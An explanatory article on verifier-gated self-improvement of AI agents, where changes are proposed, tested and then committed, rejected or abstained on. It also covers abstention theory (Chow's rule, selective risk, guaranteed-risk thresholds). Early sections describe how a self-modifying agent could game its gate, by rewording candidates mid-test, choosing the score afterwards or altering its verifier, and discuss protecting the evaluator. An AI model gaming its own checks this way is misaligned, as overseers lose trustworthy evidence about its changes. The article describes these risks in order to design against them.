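# Verifier-Gated Expansion: Propose, Verify, Commit or Reject, with Calibrated Abstention

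## What is a propose, verify, commit or reject loop?

In a propose, verify, commit or reject loop, a system proposes changes to itself one at a time and keeps only those that pass an independent check. A software team that merges new code only after the tests pass works similarly. In current AI research, the system is usually an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a code interpreter to carry out a task over many steps. The literature has no settled name for the pattern. "Verifier-gated expansion" describes it but is not an established term, and researchers write of acceptance gates, admission checks and improvement certificates.

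For example, the behavior of an agent that corrects and fills in spreadsheets might depend on a page or two of written instructions, which the agent can edit. A test program scores each version of the instructions on the same 200 tasks. The agent proposes adding an instruction to check the column headings before writing any formula. The version of the agent in use today is the incumbent, and the version with the added instruction is the candidate. The proposer is whatever generates candidates, which here is the agent itself. The test program is the verifier because it produces evidence about the candidate, and the gate is the rule that turns this evidence into a decision. Committing makes the candidate the new incumbent.

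Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built something very similar to this in *SkillOpt*. A second model reads records of the agent's successes and failures and drafts small edits to its instruction document, and the gate accepts an edit only if it strictly raises the score on a separate set of tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% of the test tasks without an instruction document and 80.7% with the final one. The final documents were at most about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long and incorporated only one to four accepted edits.

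### One cycle, step by step

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful protocol for a single cycle, which begins with a proposal. The agent may draft several new lines, try them on practice tasks and drop the weak ones. This screening can be entirely informal because nothing has entered the system yet.

The protocol then freezes the candidate's exact text, the incumbent it will be compared with, the score, and the method for drawing tasks, all before any decisive test runs. Otherwise, the agent could reword the candidate during testing, and the result would not apply to any single version. It could also choose the score afterwards, and could probably find one on which the candidate wins.

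The verifier then runs both versions on the same confirmation data, which should be tasks that the proposer has not used and that are reserved for this decision. A verifier can also be a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, or a person, but the candidate must never be able to alter it. For this reason, Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to confirmation data and the bookkeeping in a protected layer. Similarly, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent may rewrite the critics it uses while working, but not the final assessment that scores it. A proposal to change the assessment itself needs a separate justification, because a pass under the old rules is not evidence for the new ones.

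After the gate decides, the system must record the outcome, including failed and interrupted attempts, because an attempt missing from the log amounts to an uncounted retry. The next proposal then starts from the current incumbent, which includes the new line only if the system committed it.

This last step gives the loop its main guarantee. If the first version passed the checks and every replacement must pass them too, then the version in use has always passed. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) derive this by induction in *EPOCH*, a system that searches for algorithms and proofs. They acknowledge that this guarantees little on its own, because a version that passes every check can still fail on a class of inputs the checker misses.

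### What the loop can change

"Expansion" covers anything that later runs of the system will load. In the example it is a line of instructions. It can also be a skill (a reusable procedure, written as text or code), a fact in the agent's long-term memory, a part of its program, or the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Wei and colleagues study changes to everything except the weights, because people can read text and code, compare versions, and make edits even when a company keeps the weights private. An agent that distills a log into a new procedure has revised itself, but one that only appends to the log under fixed rules has not.

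The loop can also handle changes to a model's weights. In a short demonstration with an image classifier, Wu and colleagues had the gate commit one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), then reject a second candidate trained from it. Committing a checkpoint approves only that checkpoint. If a lower learning rate produced the better checkpoint, the test does not show that the lower rate will help in future runs, so adopting it as standing policy would require evidence from repeated runs.

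Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, uses "verified expansion" more narrowly, for changes that bring new tasks within reach rather than make old solutions easier to find. In an experiment on repairing small logic programs, feedback from failed attempts cut the average number of verifier calls from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent could solve exactly the same 2,187 targets. Only wider permission to edit the programs brought a new target within reach, one that no program under the old permission could match. Both kinds of change can go through a gate, and a higher benchmark score does not show which occurred.

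Ordinary training has no gate on individual updates. The training program computes an update from a batch of examples, applies it, and moves on to the next batch, many thousands of times. A bad update stays in the model until later updates undo it. Teams do compare checkpoints and release the best one, which is a kind of gate, but it comes after a very long run of unchecked updates.

When a model writes ten answers to a question and a verifier picks the best one, the selection includes a check but doesn't change the model that receives the next question. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about methods in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, where the gain fades when the episode ends. Picking the wrong answer spoils only that answer, whereas a wrong commit affects every later task, and later proposals build on it.

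### From proof to measurement

The strictest version of the loop is theoretical. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which generates possible rewrites together with proofs about them. The program must prove that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further, so the rewrite must also beat waiting for a better one. For this reason Schmidhuber could show that each accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources. The drawback is missed improvements (better candidates that the gate does not commit), because the machine must ignore every change whose benefit it cannot prove.

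Almost no change to a working coding agent can be proved to help. Whether an extra search tool helps, for example, depends on the model and the tasks in ways that nobody can write down as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with measured performance. Its agent rewrites its own code, and a benchmark scores each new version. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20%.

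The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes less strictly than the loop in the spreadsheet example. It archives every version that compiles and can still edit code, including versions that score worse, and uses scores only to influence which version it modifies next. Zhang and colleagues keep the weaker versions because they can lead to better ones. This happened twice during the SWE-bench run, at rounds 4 and 56, when a version scored below its parent but its descendants went on to outscore every earlier version. A gate that keeps only improvements would have discarded both lower-scoring versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, goes further and guides its search by how productive whole lineages are.

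This objection is fair when a strict gate is used for search, but weaker when the gate decides which version runs later tasks. Wei and colleagues note that a version can stay in an archive for further search without being promoted to run those tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a variant with the opposite policy, which always built on its most recent working version, progressed more slowly because one poor modification hampered those that followed. Wu and colleagues keep the strict gate but replace the proof with a statistical certificate, which raises its own questions once the same gate handles hundreds of proposals.

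### Three outcomes

A rewrite may be useful even if a Gödel machine finds no proof that it is. Measurements can be inconclusive too, so a gate can have a third outcome, which is to abstain, or decline to decide because the evidence is too weak. Suppose the two versions of the spreadsheet agent get the same result on all but eight of the 200 tasks. The gate commits if the candidate solves all eight and rejects if the incumbent does. If the candidate solves five and the incumbent solves the other three, the candidate's score is one percentage point higher, but that could easily be luck, so the gate should abstain.

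Yang and colleagues' rule would commit the five-to-three edit because it requires only a higher score. Wang and colleagues use the same split as an example of evidence that should not be enough to commit an edit. But their gate counts every outcome other than a commit as an abstention, so it does not separate edits that did harm from edits that only lacked support.

Rejecting and abstaining both keep the incumbent, but they are worth separating because they leave different records and lead to different next steps. In Guo and colleagues' system, a failed check goes into memory as a counterexample that later proposals can draw on, while an unresolved check leaves the claim pending. A test machine crash, for example, leaves a check unresolved because it provides no evidence about the edit. For the spreadsheet agent, a rejection would send the failed line back to the proposer along with the tasks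 it broke, so that the next draft avoids the same mistake. After an abstention, the system could run more tasks or escalate the case to a stronger and more expensive verifier, often a person. Recording the abstention as a rejection would steer the proposer away from an idea that may be good.

Designs differ in how they separate rejection from abstention. In *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking the claims of financial agents, only a deterministic check can establish a violation, and a failure reported by a learned model counts as an abstention. *Bounded Loops* (2026) instead restricts abstentions. Its gate may abstain only if the call to it was malformed or a file that anchors the check is missing. An empty or garbled submission counts as a rejection, on the ground that having nothing to check is itself a finding. The two rules are mostly compatible, since an empty submission is a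 fault that a deterministic check can establish.

### How often an approval is wrong

A verifier that works from a sample of tasks makes two kinds of error. In a false positive, it approves a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. If the gate commits that candidate, the result is a false commit, even if the edit merely makes no useful difference. A commit that leaves the system worse is a harmful commit. In a false negative, the verifier fails to approve a real improvement, which leads to a missed improvement.

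Statisticians handle the first error with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the new line does not help. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favorable as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the new line has no effect, each of the eight tasks where the versions differ is a coin flip. The probability of winning all eight is then 1 in 256, or 0.4%, and the probability of winning five or more is 36%. A gate might commit when the p-value is below 5%.

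The share of such commits that are false can exceed 5%, because it depends on the base rate, the share of proposals that are real improvements. The p-value assumes that the candidate is no better, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found this misreading of the p-value in textbooks and in the documentation of companies that sell testing software.

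Suppose the agent makes 100 proposals, of which 10 are real improvements. A lenient gate approves 90% of the real improvements and 10% of the rest. A strict gate approves 60% of the real improvements and 1% of the rest.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvements committed (of 10) | 9 | 6 |
| Other proposals committed (of 90) | 9 | 0.9 |
| Total commits | 18 | 6.9 |
| Share of commits that are false | 50% | 13% |
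| Improvements missed | 1 | 4 |

Half of the lenient gate's commits are false, although it is wrong about only one in ten of the useless proposals, simply because there are so many more of them. Kohavi and colleagues give the general formula. Write π for the share of proposals that are not improvements, α for the rate at which the gate approves those, and 1 − β for the rate at which it approves real improvements (the power of the test). Then

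share of commits that are false = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)).

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* calculates that 36% of significant results in a series of drug trials would be false if one effect in ten were real and the trials had 80% power and the conventional 5% threshold. The share is much higher when power is low. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to the old page and 12 of 75 to the new one, a gain of 337% with a p-value of about 0.01. They estimate that such a small test has about 3% power. Even if one idea in three at that company were a real improvement, a significant result from such a test would be false 63% of the time.

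The base rate can also change during a run. Improvements probably get scarcer as the instructions get better. If only 2 proposals in 100 were real improvements, the lenient gate would make about 12 commits, about 10 of them false. Which gate is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The lenient gate's three extra improvements may be worth having if a false commit merely adds a useless line, but probably not if it breaks tasks the agent used to solve.

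Some verifiers, particularly language models acting as judges, can output a confidence instead of a p-value. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a calibrated judge assigns each of 100 edits an 80% chance of being an improvement, about 80 of them are improvements. A calibrated confidence already accounts for the base rate, at least while the mix of proposals stays the same. A gate can weigh it directly against the harm from a false commit and the harm from a missed improvement, which also determine when abstaining is better.

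## When is it better to abstain than to decide?

The theory of abstention grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. Chow studied machines that read digits printed in magnetic ink on checks, where worn print and electrical noise can make one digit look like another. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957), the machine may reject a character instead of guessing. A second scan or a person can then read it.

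### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, a correct reading costs nothing and a rejection costs c. Write p for the probability that the likeliest character is the right one, given the signal. Reading the character then has an expected cost of 1 − p, while rejecting it costs c whatever the character is. Reading is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, so the machine should answer only when

p ≥ 1 − c.

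If a misread digit costs $10 to correct and a clerk can type in a rejected one for 50 cents, c is 0.05, and the machine should read only the digits it has at least a 95% chance of getting right. With two possible answers, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so deciding is always better than abstaining if c is above 0.5.

Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, calculates how much rejection reduces errors. A case right at the rejection threshold has a probability c of being wrong. At c = 0.05, rejecting 100 more borderline cases removes about 5 errors and discards about 95 correct readings. As the error rate falls, each further error avoided requires rejecting more correct readings. In one of Chow's examples, two equally common characters produce signals that follow overlapping bell curves. If the centers of the curves are two standard deviations apart,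 a machine that always answers is wrong 15.9% of the time. Chow's formulas imply that rejecting the most ambiguous 20% of signals reduces errors to 7.7% of all signals, but reducing them to 1.8% requires rejecting 52%.

All of this assumes that the machine has the right probabilities. If it does, we can calculate its error rate from how often it rejects at each threshold, without checking any of its readings. Chow suggested using this relationship to test the probabilities. If the measured trade-off between errors and rejections differs from the predicted one, the model behind the probabilities is wrong. The same test would be sensible for a language model that acts as a judge, since nothing ensures that its stated confidence is accurate.

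### Coverage and selective risk

The vocabulary that later work uses comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f predicts an answer for an input x, and g decides whether to give it: g(x) = 1 means answer and g(x) = 0 means abstain. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases:

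coverage φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ

Here E is the average over all cases, Y is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes R the error rate among answered cases. Abstaining on everything avoids all errors but gives zero coverage, so R and coverage are informative only together.

Suppose a judge predicts whether each of ten edits to the spreadsheet agent's instructions is an improvement, and long tests later show which predictions were right. The table sorts the predictions from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the judge answers only that case and those above it.

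| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

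Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. It stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% because of one confident mistake, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and ends at 30%, the error rate of a judge that always answers. With thousands of cases the curve would be much smoother, and with a good confidence score it would mostly rise as coverage increases.

The area under the curve is a common summary, as Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification*. For the ten cases, it is roughly the average of the last column, or 15%. A perfect ranking, with the same three errors at the bottom, would score 6%, and a random ranking would score 30% on average.

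The curve uses confidence only to sort the cases, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, could therefore use the largest output of an image classifier's final layer as its confidence, although such outputs are often poor estimates of probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it always answered, 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage. The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. On the larger ImageNet collection, at 60% coverage, this score gave an error rate of 10%, while a score based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off gave more than 20% with the same kind of classifier.

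### Three problems with one solution

Chow's rule needs a penalty for abstaining, which people often cannot specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting penalties for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. A team may find it easier to say that at most 5% of answers may be wrong, or that its reviewers can handle only 30% of the cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that the solutions to all three problems have the same form.

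In each problem, the best classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it only if that expected loss is below a threshold. Only the threshold differs between the problems. If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is the chance of being wrong.

| What the team specifies | What it wants | Threshold on the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| A cost c for each abstention | Lowest total cost | c itself |
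| A maximum selective risk | Highest coverage | The highest value that keeps the average risk of answered cases within the limit |
| A minimum coverage | Lowest selective risk | The value at which coverage just reaches the minimum |

The best rule answers the cases with the lowest chance of error first and abstains once that chance passes a chosen threshold. To see why, suppose a rule answers a case with a 30% chance of error and abstains on an equally common case with a 10% chance. Answering the second case instead of the first would lower the risk without changing coverage.

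In the table of ten predictions, all three approaches can result in answering the first seven cases and abstaining on the last three. If the penalty for an abstention is 0.3, Chow's rule answers every case with a confidence of at least 0.7. The total penalty is then 1.9, for one error and three abstentions, compared with 3 for answering everything. A 15% limit on selective risk also allows seven answers, as does a requirement to cover at least 70% of cases. A team that sets a quota for its reviewers has in effect set a penalty for abstaining, even if it never calculates that penalty.

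Cases exactly at the threshold need separate treatment. In one of Chow's examples, signals are either unambiguous or ambiguous to the same degree, so a fixed rule must reject either all of the ambiguous ones or none. Rejecting each ambiguous signal with a suitable probability allows any level of coverage in between. Franc and colleagues include this randomization in their general solution.

A limit on average risk can still let through individual risky cases. Under the 15% limit, the judge answers the case with a confidence of 0.74, which has a 26% chance of error if the confidence is accurate, because the safer cases bring the average down. Similarly, a gate that limits only the share of harmful commits could let through an edit that nobody would accept on its own, provided that it also commits enough trivial edits. Chow's rule does not allow this because it compares each case's chance of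 error separately with the penalty for abstaining.

The proof assumes that the true chance of error in each case is known. In practice a system has to estimate it, and Franc and colleagues give two methods for learning a suitable score from examples. For the versions with a limit on risk or coverage, the score only has to rank cases correctly. Choosing a cutoff from limited data so that the limit holds is a further statistical problem.

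### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

A learner can sometimes avoid all errors without using probabilities. Suppose the spreadsheet agent's tool fails on every file above some fixed but unknown size. It has opened a 40 MB file and failed on a 60 MB one. Every cutoff that fits these observations lies between 40 and 60 MB, so they all predict success below 40 MB and failure above 60 MB. A learner that answers only in those two ranges and abstains in between will never be wrong.

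El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this strategy in general. They assume that the correct answers follow, without noise, some rule from a known set of hypotheses. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all its training examples and answers a new case only if the remaining hypotheses agree. The true rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer is always correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this perfect learning. No learner that is guaranteed to be correct whenever it answers can answer more cases. For example, if cutoffs of 45 and 55 MB both fit the data, any answer for a 50 MB file would be wrong under one of them.

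The cost is in coverage, which grows as data rules out hypotheses. If there are N hypotheses and m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, coverage is at least 92.8% with 95% probability, and with 10,000 examples it is at least 99.3%. An ordinary learner that picks any hypothesis consistent with the 1,000 examples and always answers has an error rate of at most 0.8%, with the same probability. The abstaining learner may therefore have to abstain on 7% of cases to avoid errors on less than 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct problems in which the learner must abstain this much, up to a constant factor.

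With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no useful guarantee. In one example, the data points lie on two facing arcs, and the hypotheses are all the straight lines that could separate one group from the other. However many points the learner has seen, some line that fits them would put the next point on the wrong side, so coverage stays at zero. Results are much better on easier data. If the points come from a mixture of a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training points, apart from a logarithmic factor that grows quickly with the number of features. The strategy is also practical for straight-line classifiers. The program adds the new point to the training data once with each label, checks whether a line can still separate the groups, and abstains if one can in both cases.

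The argument fails when the data is noisy, because the true rule may no longer fit it. If the tool fails on a 30 MB file because of a network fault, no size cutoff explains all three observations, so no hypothesis remains. A wrong label can also eliminate the best hypothesis and leave worse ones that happen to agree. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that, in the worst case, every hypothesis makes errors on every part of the data, so no amount of abstaining helps.

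They settle for the weaker goal of doing as well as the best available hypothesis on the cases the learner answers. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, not just those with no errors, and again answers only where all of them agree. With high probability the best hypothesis is in this group, so the learner's answers match it. Those answers may still often be wrong if the best hypothesis is poor. Coverage also grows more slowly. At best, their bound on the share of abstentions shrinks like 1/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data rather than twice as much.

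A practical version retrains the classifier while forcing it to give the opposite of its original answer on the new case. If the training error hardly rises, the data gives little evidence for either answer, and the classifier should abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener compared this method on six medical datasets with the usual one, which abstains near the boundary between the classes. The new method did better on five and about the same on the sixth. On Pima, a diabetes dataset, the usual method's error rate never fell below 8% however much it abstained, while the new method's fell to zero.

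A gate that relies on a proof checker is close to the noise-free case, since the verdict on a given proof does not vary. But like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it misses improvements that it cannot prove. An agent's benchmark score is noisier because the same version may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A gate that uses such scores always has some chance of making a bad commit, and how much risk is acceptable depends on how harmful a bad commit would be compared with a missed improvement.

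### Thresholds for commits

For a commit, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Chow's 1957 paper already allows for this, noting that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Let b be the gain from committing a good change, L the loss from committing a bad one, and p the probability that the change is good. Compared with always making the right choice, committing has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and keeping the incumbent has an expected cost of pb, the improvement that the system may be missing. Committing is cheaper when (1 − p)L < pb, which gives

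commit only if p > L / (b + L).

If a bad change does four times as much harm as a good one does good (b = 1 and L = 4), the threshold is 0.8. The same values can be used to compare the two gates described earlier. The lenient gate committed 9 real improvements and 9 other proposals, and the strict gate committed 6 and 0.9. If all the other proposals are harmful, the lenient gate's net result is 9 − 36 = −27, and the strict gate's is 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. The lenient gate does better only if L is below about 0.37.

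Now suppose the gate can also ask for a review that costs k and reveals whether the change is good. The review is cheaper than keeping the incumbent when k < pb, and cheaper than committing when k < (1 − p)L. It is therefore the best choice when

k/b < p < 1 − k/L.

With k = 0.2, the gate should keep the incumbent below 0.2, send the proposal for review between 0.2 and 0.95, and commit it without review above 0.95.

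| Probability that the change is good | Cost of keeping the incumbent | Cost of committing | Cost of a review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.20 | Keep |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.20 | Commit |

If b and L are both 1, this is Chow's rule again, with k as the penalty for abstaining. Review is most valuable at p = 0.8, where committing and keeping the incumbent have equal expected value. Once k exceeds bL/(b + L), which is also 0.8 here, no case is worth reviewing. The lower threshold does not depend on L. Making bad commits ten times as harmful moves the upper threshold from 0.95 to 0.995 but leaves the lower one at 0.2, because a review that is always correct prevents bad commits, so the lower threshold depends only on whether the possible improvement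 is worth the reviewer's time. Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they misjudge one in twenty good changes and one in twenty bad ones, the range for review narrows to between about 0.35 and 0.94.

The gate still has to estimate p from its evidence, which it can do with Bayes' rule. Suppose 10% of proposed edits are good, and that on tasks where the edited version and the incumbent perform differently, a good edit wins 80% of the time and a bad edit wins 30%. An edit that wins seven of eight such tasks has a 97% chance of being good, so the gate commits it. An edit that wins five has a 26% chance and goes to review. An edit that wins four has less than a 4% chance, so the incumbent stays. If only 2% of proposed edits were good, an edit with seven wins would have an 85% chance of being good and would need review.

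Since the thresholds apply to p itself, the judge needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. If it outputs 0.97 when the true probability is 0.90, the gate commits at an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.20 for a review. Fisch and colleagues describe a similar problem in predicting lung cancer. A patient with a 30% risk will most likely not develop the disease, so "no cancer" is usually the right prediction, but the doctor needs to know about the 30%. Their method therefore abstains when the confidence estimate looks unreliable, even if the prediction is probably correct. A gate has good reason to do the same near its upper threshold, where a small error in p can determine whether anyone reviews the change.

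### How a commit differs from an answer

The theory adds up losses case by case and assumes that the classifier's earlier answers don't change the source of later cases. But a commit affects later tasks, so b and L are not constant. An edit that breaks 1% of tasks causes 10 failures if it stays in use for 1,000 tasks and 300 if it stays for 30,000. The loss depends largely on how soon someone notices and restores the previous version. If fast rollback cut L from 4 to 1, the upper threshold in the example would fall from 0.95 to 0.8, and far fewer changes would need a review.

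When a machine rejects a character, somebody still has to read it, whereas a gate that abstains leaves a working incumbent in place, and the candidate can come back later with more evidence. If a good edit passes a week later, abstaining has lost one week of the improvement, which may be much less than b. This makes waiting more attractive than the formulas suggest, particularly when the system runs new tasks anyway and collecting the extra evidence takes almost no additional work.

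Commits also change what the proposer suggests next, so a judge's confidence may be accurate for the first hundred edits and wrong for the next hundred. A correct estimate of a candidate's own merit can also leave out part of its value. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, some low-scoring versions led to better ones.

Finally, changes can interact. An instruction to check the column headings and an instruction to finish in fewer steps might each help the original agent but do harm together, because the agent skips other checks to save steps. The value of the second instruction then depends on whether the gate has already committed the first. Its p, b and L have to be estimated against the current incumbent, and an estimate made before the last commit may no longer hold.

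## How can an abstention threshold be set so that it keeps its promise?

Chow's rule and its relatives treat the chance of error in each case as known. A real system has only a confidence score of uncertain quality and a limited number of cases labeled with the right answer. A threshold that looks safe on those cases may let through many more errors on new ones.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score ranks well if wrong predictions get lower scores than right ones. It is calibrated if it matches how often the predictions are right. A score can have either property without the other. Suppose two judges each predict whether ten edits are improvements, and each is right about seven of them. The penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, so Chow's rule accepts predictions with confidence of at least 0.8.

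| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right predictions | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in the three wrong predictions | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ranking | Perfect | None |
| Calibration | Poor | Perfect |
| Total cost with Chow's threshold of 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Total cost with the best possible threshold | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Judge A's predictions at 0.90 are always wrong, so a gate that uses its scores uncorrected accepts all ten predictions, including three errors. Labeled cases would show that a threshold of 0.95 removes every error. Judge B's scores are accurate, and the gate rightly abstains on everything, but no threshold can do better because the scores don't indicate which predictions are wrong.

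A threshold calculated directly from costs therefore needs calibrated scores. A threshold set from labeled cases only needs scores that rank the cases correctly. Labeled cases can also correct Judge A's calibration by showing how often answers it scores at 0.90 are right, but rescaling Judge B's scores would not help. Some scores rank cases backwards. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. Raising the threshold for such a model lowers the accuracy of the answers it still gives.

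### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv developed an algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, that sets a threshold from labeled cases and bounds the error rate on new ones. The user chooses a limit on selective risk and a probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the m labeled cases by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the n cases that it accepts and the k errors among them.
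3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate of accepted cases.
4. If b is below the limit, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, which takes about log₂ m tries.

The bound in step 3 is the value of b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors among n cases if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were above b, so few errors would be even less likely. The right side divides δ among the tries because each one is another chance to get a low error count by luck.

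For a single threshold chosen in advance, the right side is δ. If there are no errors, the sum has only one term, (1 − b)ⁿ. With 300 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. So 300 cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most about 1%. One error would raise the bound to 1.6%, and three to 2.6%. Searching for the threshold also raises the bound. If the 300 accepted cases come from a sample of 500, the algorithm makes nine tries, and the bound with no errors is 1.7%.

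The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score can make the result useless. The search relies on a higher threshold producing fewer errors among accepted cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that with a badly skewed score the search can end far from the requested limit, so a user should check the bound the algorithm returns.

"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" (2017) tested the method on ImageNet, using about 25,000 labeled images to set the threshold. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The algorithm guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability. The network answered 59% of new images, with an actual error rate of 1.9%. When only the first guess counted, the network answered only 26% of the images under the same 2% limit. The statistical method has hardly changed since then, though networks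 have improved greatly.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how much labeled data such guarantees need. Gogulapati trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was wrong on 7.1% of test images, then looked for thresholds that would guarantee an error rate of at most 5% on accepted images. The experiment covered five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sample sizes, and divided δ = 0.05 equally among the 315 combinations. Guaranteeing 5% requires 59 accepted images without an error for a single preset threshold, and 171 when δ is split 315 ways. With only 250 images in the sample, two of the five scores could not meet the 5% limit at any threshold.

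With 1,000 images, the best score accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. That error rate was measured on one test set. The guarantee depends on the upper bound calculated from the labeled sample, which had to be below the 5% target. The actual error rate is usually well below such a bound, so the guarantee requires giving up some coverage.

### Why abstention works less well than it could

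A classifier with perfect ranking would accept all its correct answers before any wrong one. If its overall accuracy is a, it would make no errors up to a coverage of a, and at a higher coverage c its selective risk would be 1 − a/c. The judge with ten predictions in the earlier risk-coverage table had an accuracy of 70%. With perfect ranking, its selective risk would have been 0% rather than 14% at 70% coverage, and 12.5% rather than 25% at 80% coverage.

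Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide this gap into five parts. The first comes from inherently unpredictable outcomes, and better ranking can't remove it. The second arises when the model is too simple for the task, and the third when its score ranks cases badly. The fourth arises when the sample is too small to measure performance or set the threshold precisely. The fifth combines imperfect training with differences between the training data and the cases met in use.

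In their experiments, larger networks came closer to the best possible curve, while images whose labels people disagreed about widened the gap. They also compared ways of improving the score on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a network, divides all the raw outputs by one number before converting them to probabilities. It made the confidence much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the cases.

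With two possible answers, temperature scaling can't change how cases rank by confidence. With three or more it can, but Rabanser and Papernot show that this requires a rare combination of outputs. Histogram binning, another calibration method, can make the ranking worse because it gives the same score to every case within a wide range of scores.

Label smoothing, which slightly softens the training labels to discourage overconfidence, makes a network's confidence less reliable for telling errors from correct answers. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) recommends rescaling each case's raw outputs by their overall size, which largely reverses the damage.

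Researchers disagree about whether a network's internal features can improve on its stated confidence. The usual measure of how well a score ranks answers is the AUROC, the probability that a random error scores lower than a random right answer. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Gogulapati measured how far each image's features were from the average for its predicted class. Adding this distance to two ordinary confidence scores reduced the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

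Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that such failures occur because most distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which the network's confidence already reflects. Their method first removes the main directions of variation in the features, then compares what remains with correctly classified training images of the same class. Combined with ordinary confidence, it ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images.

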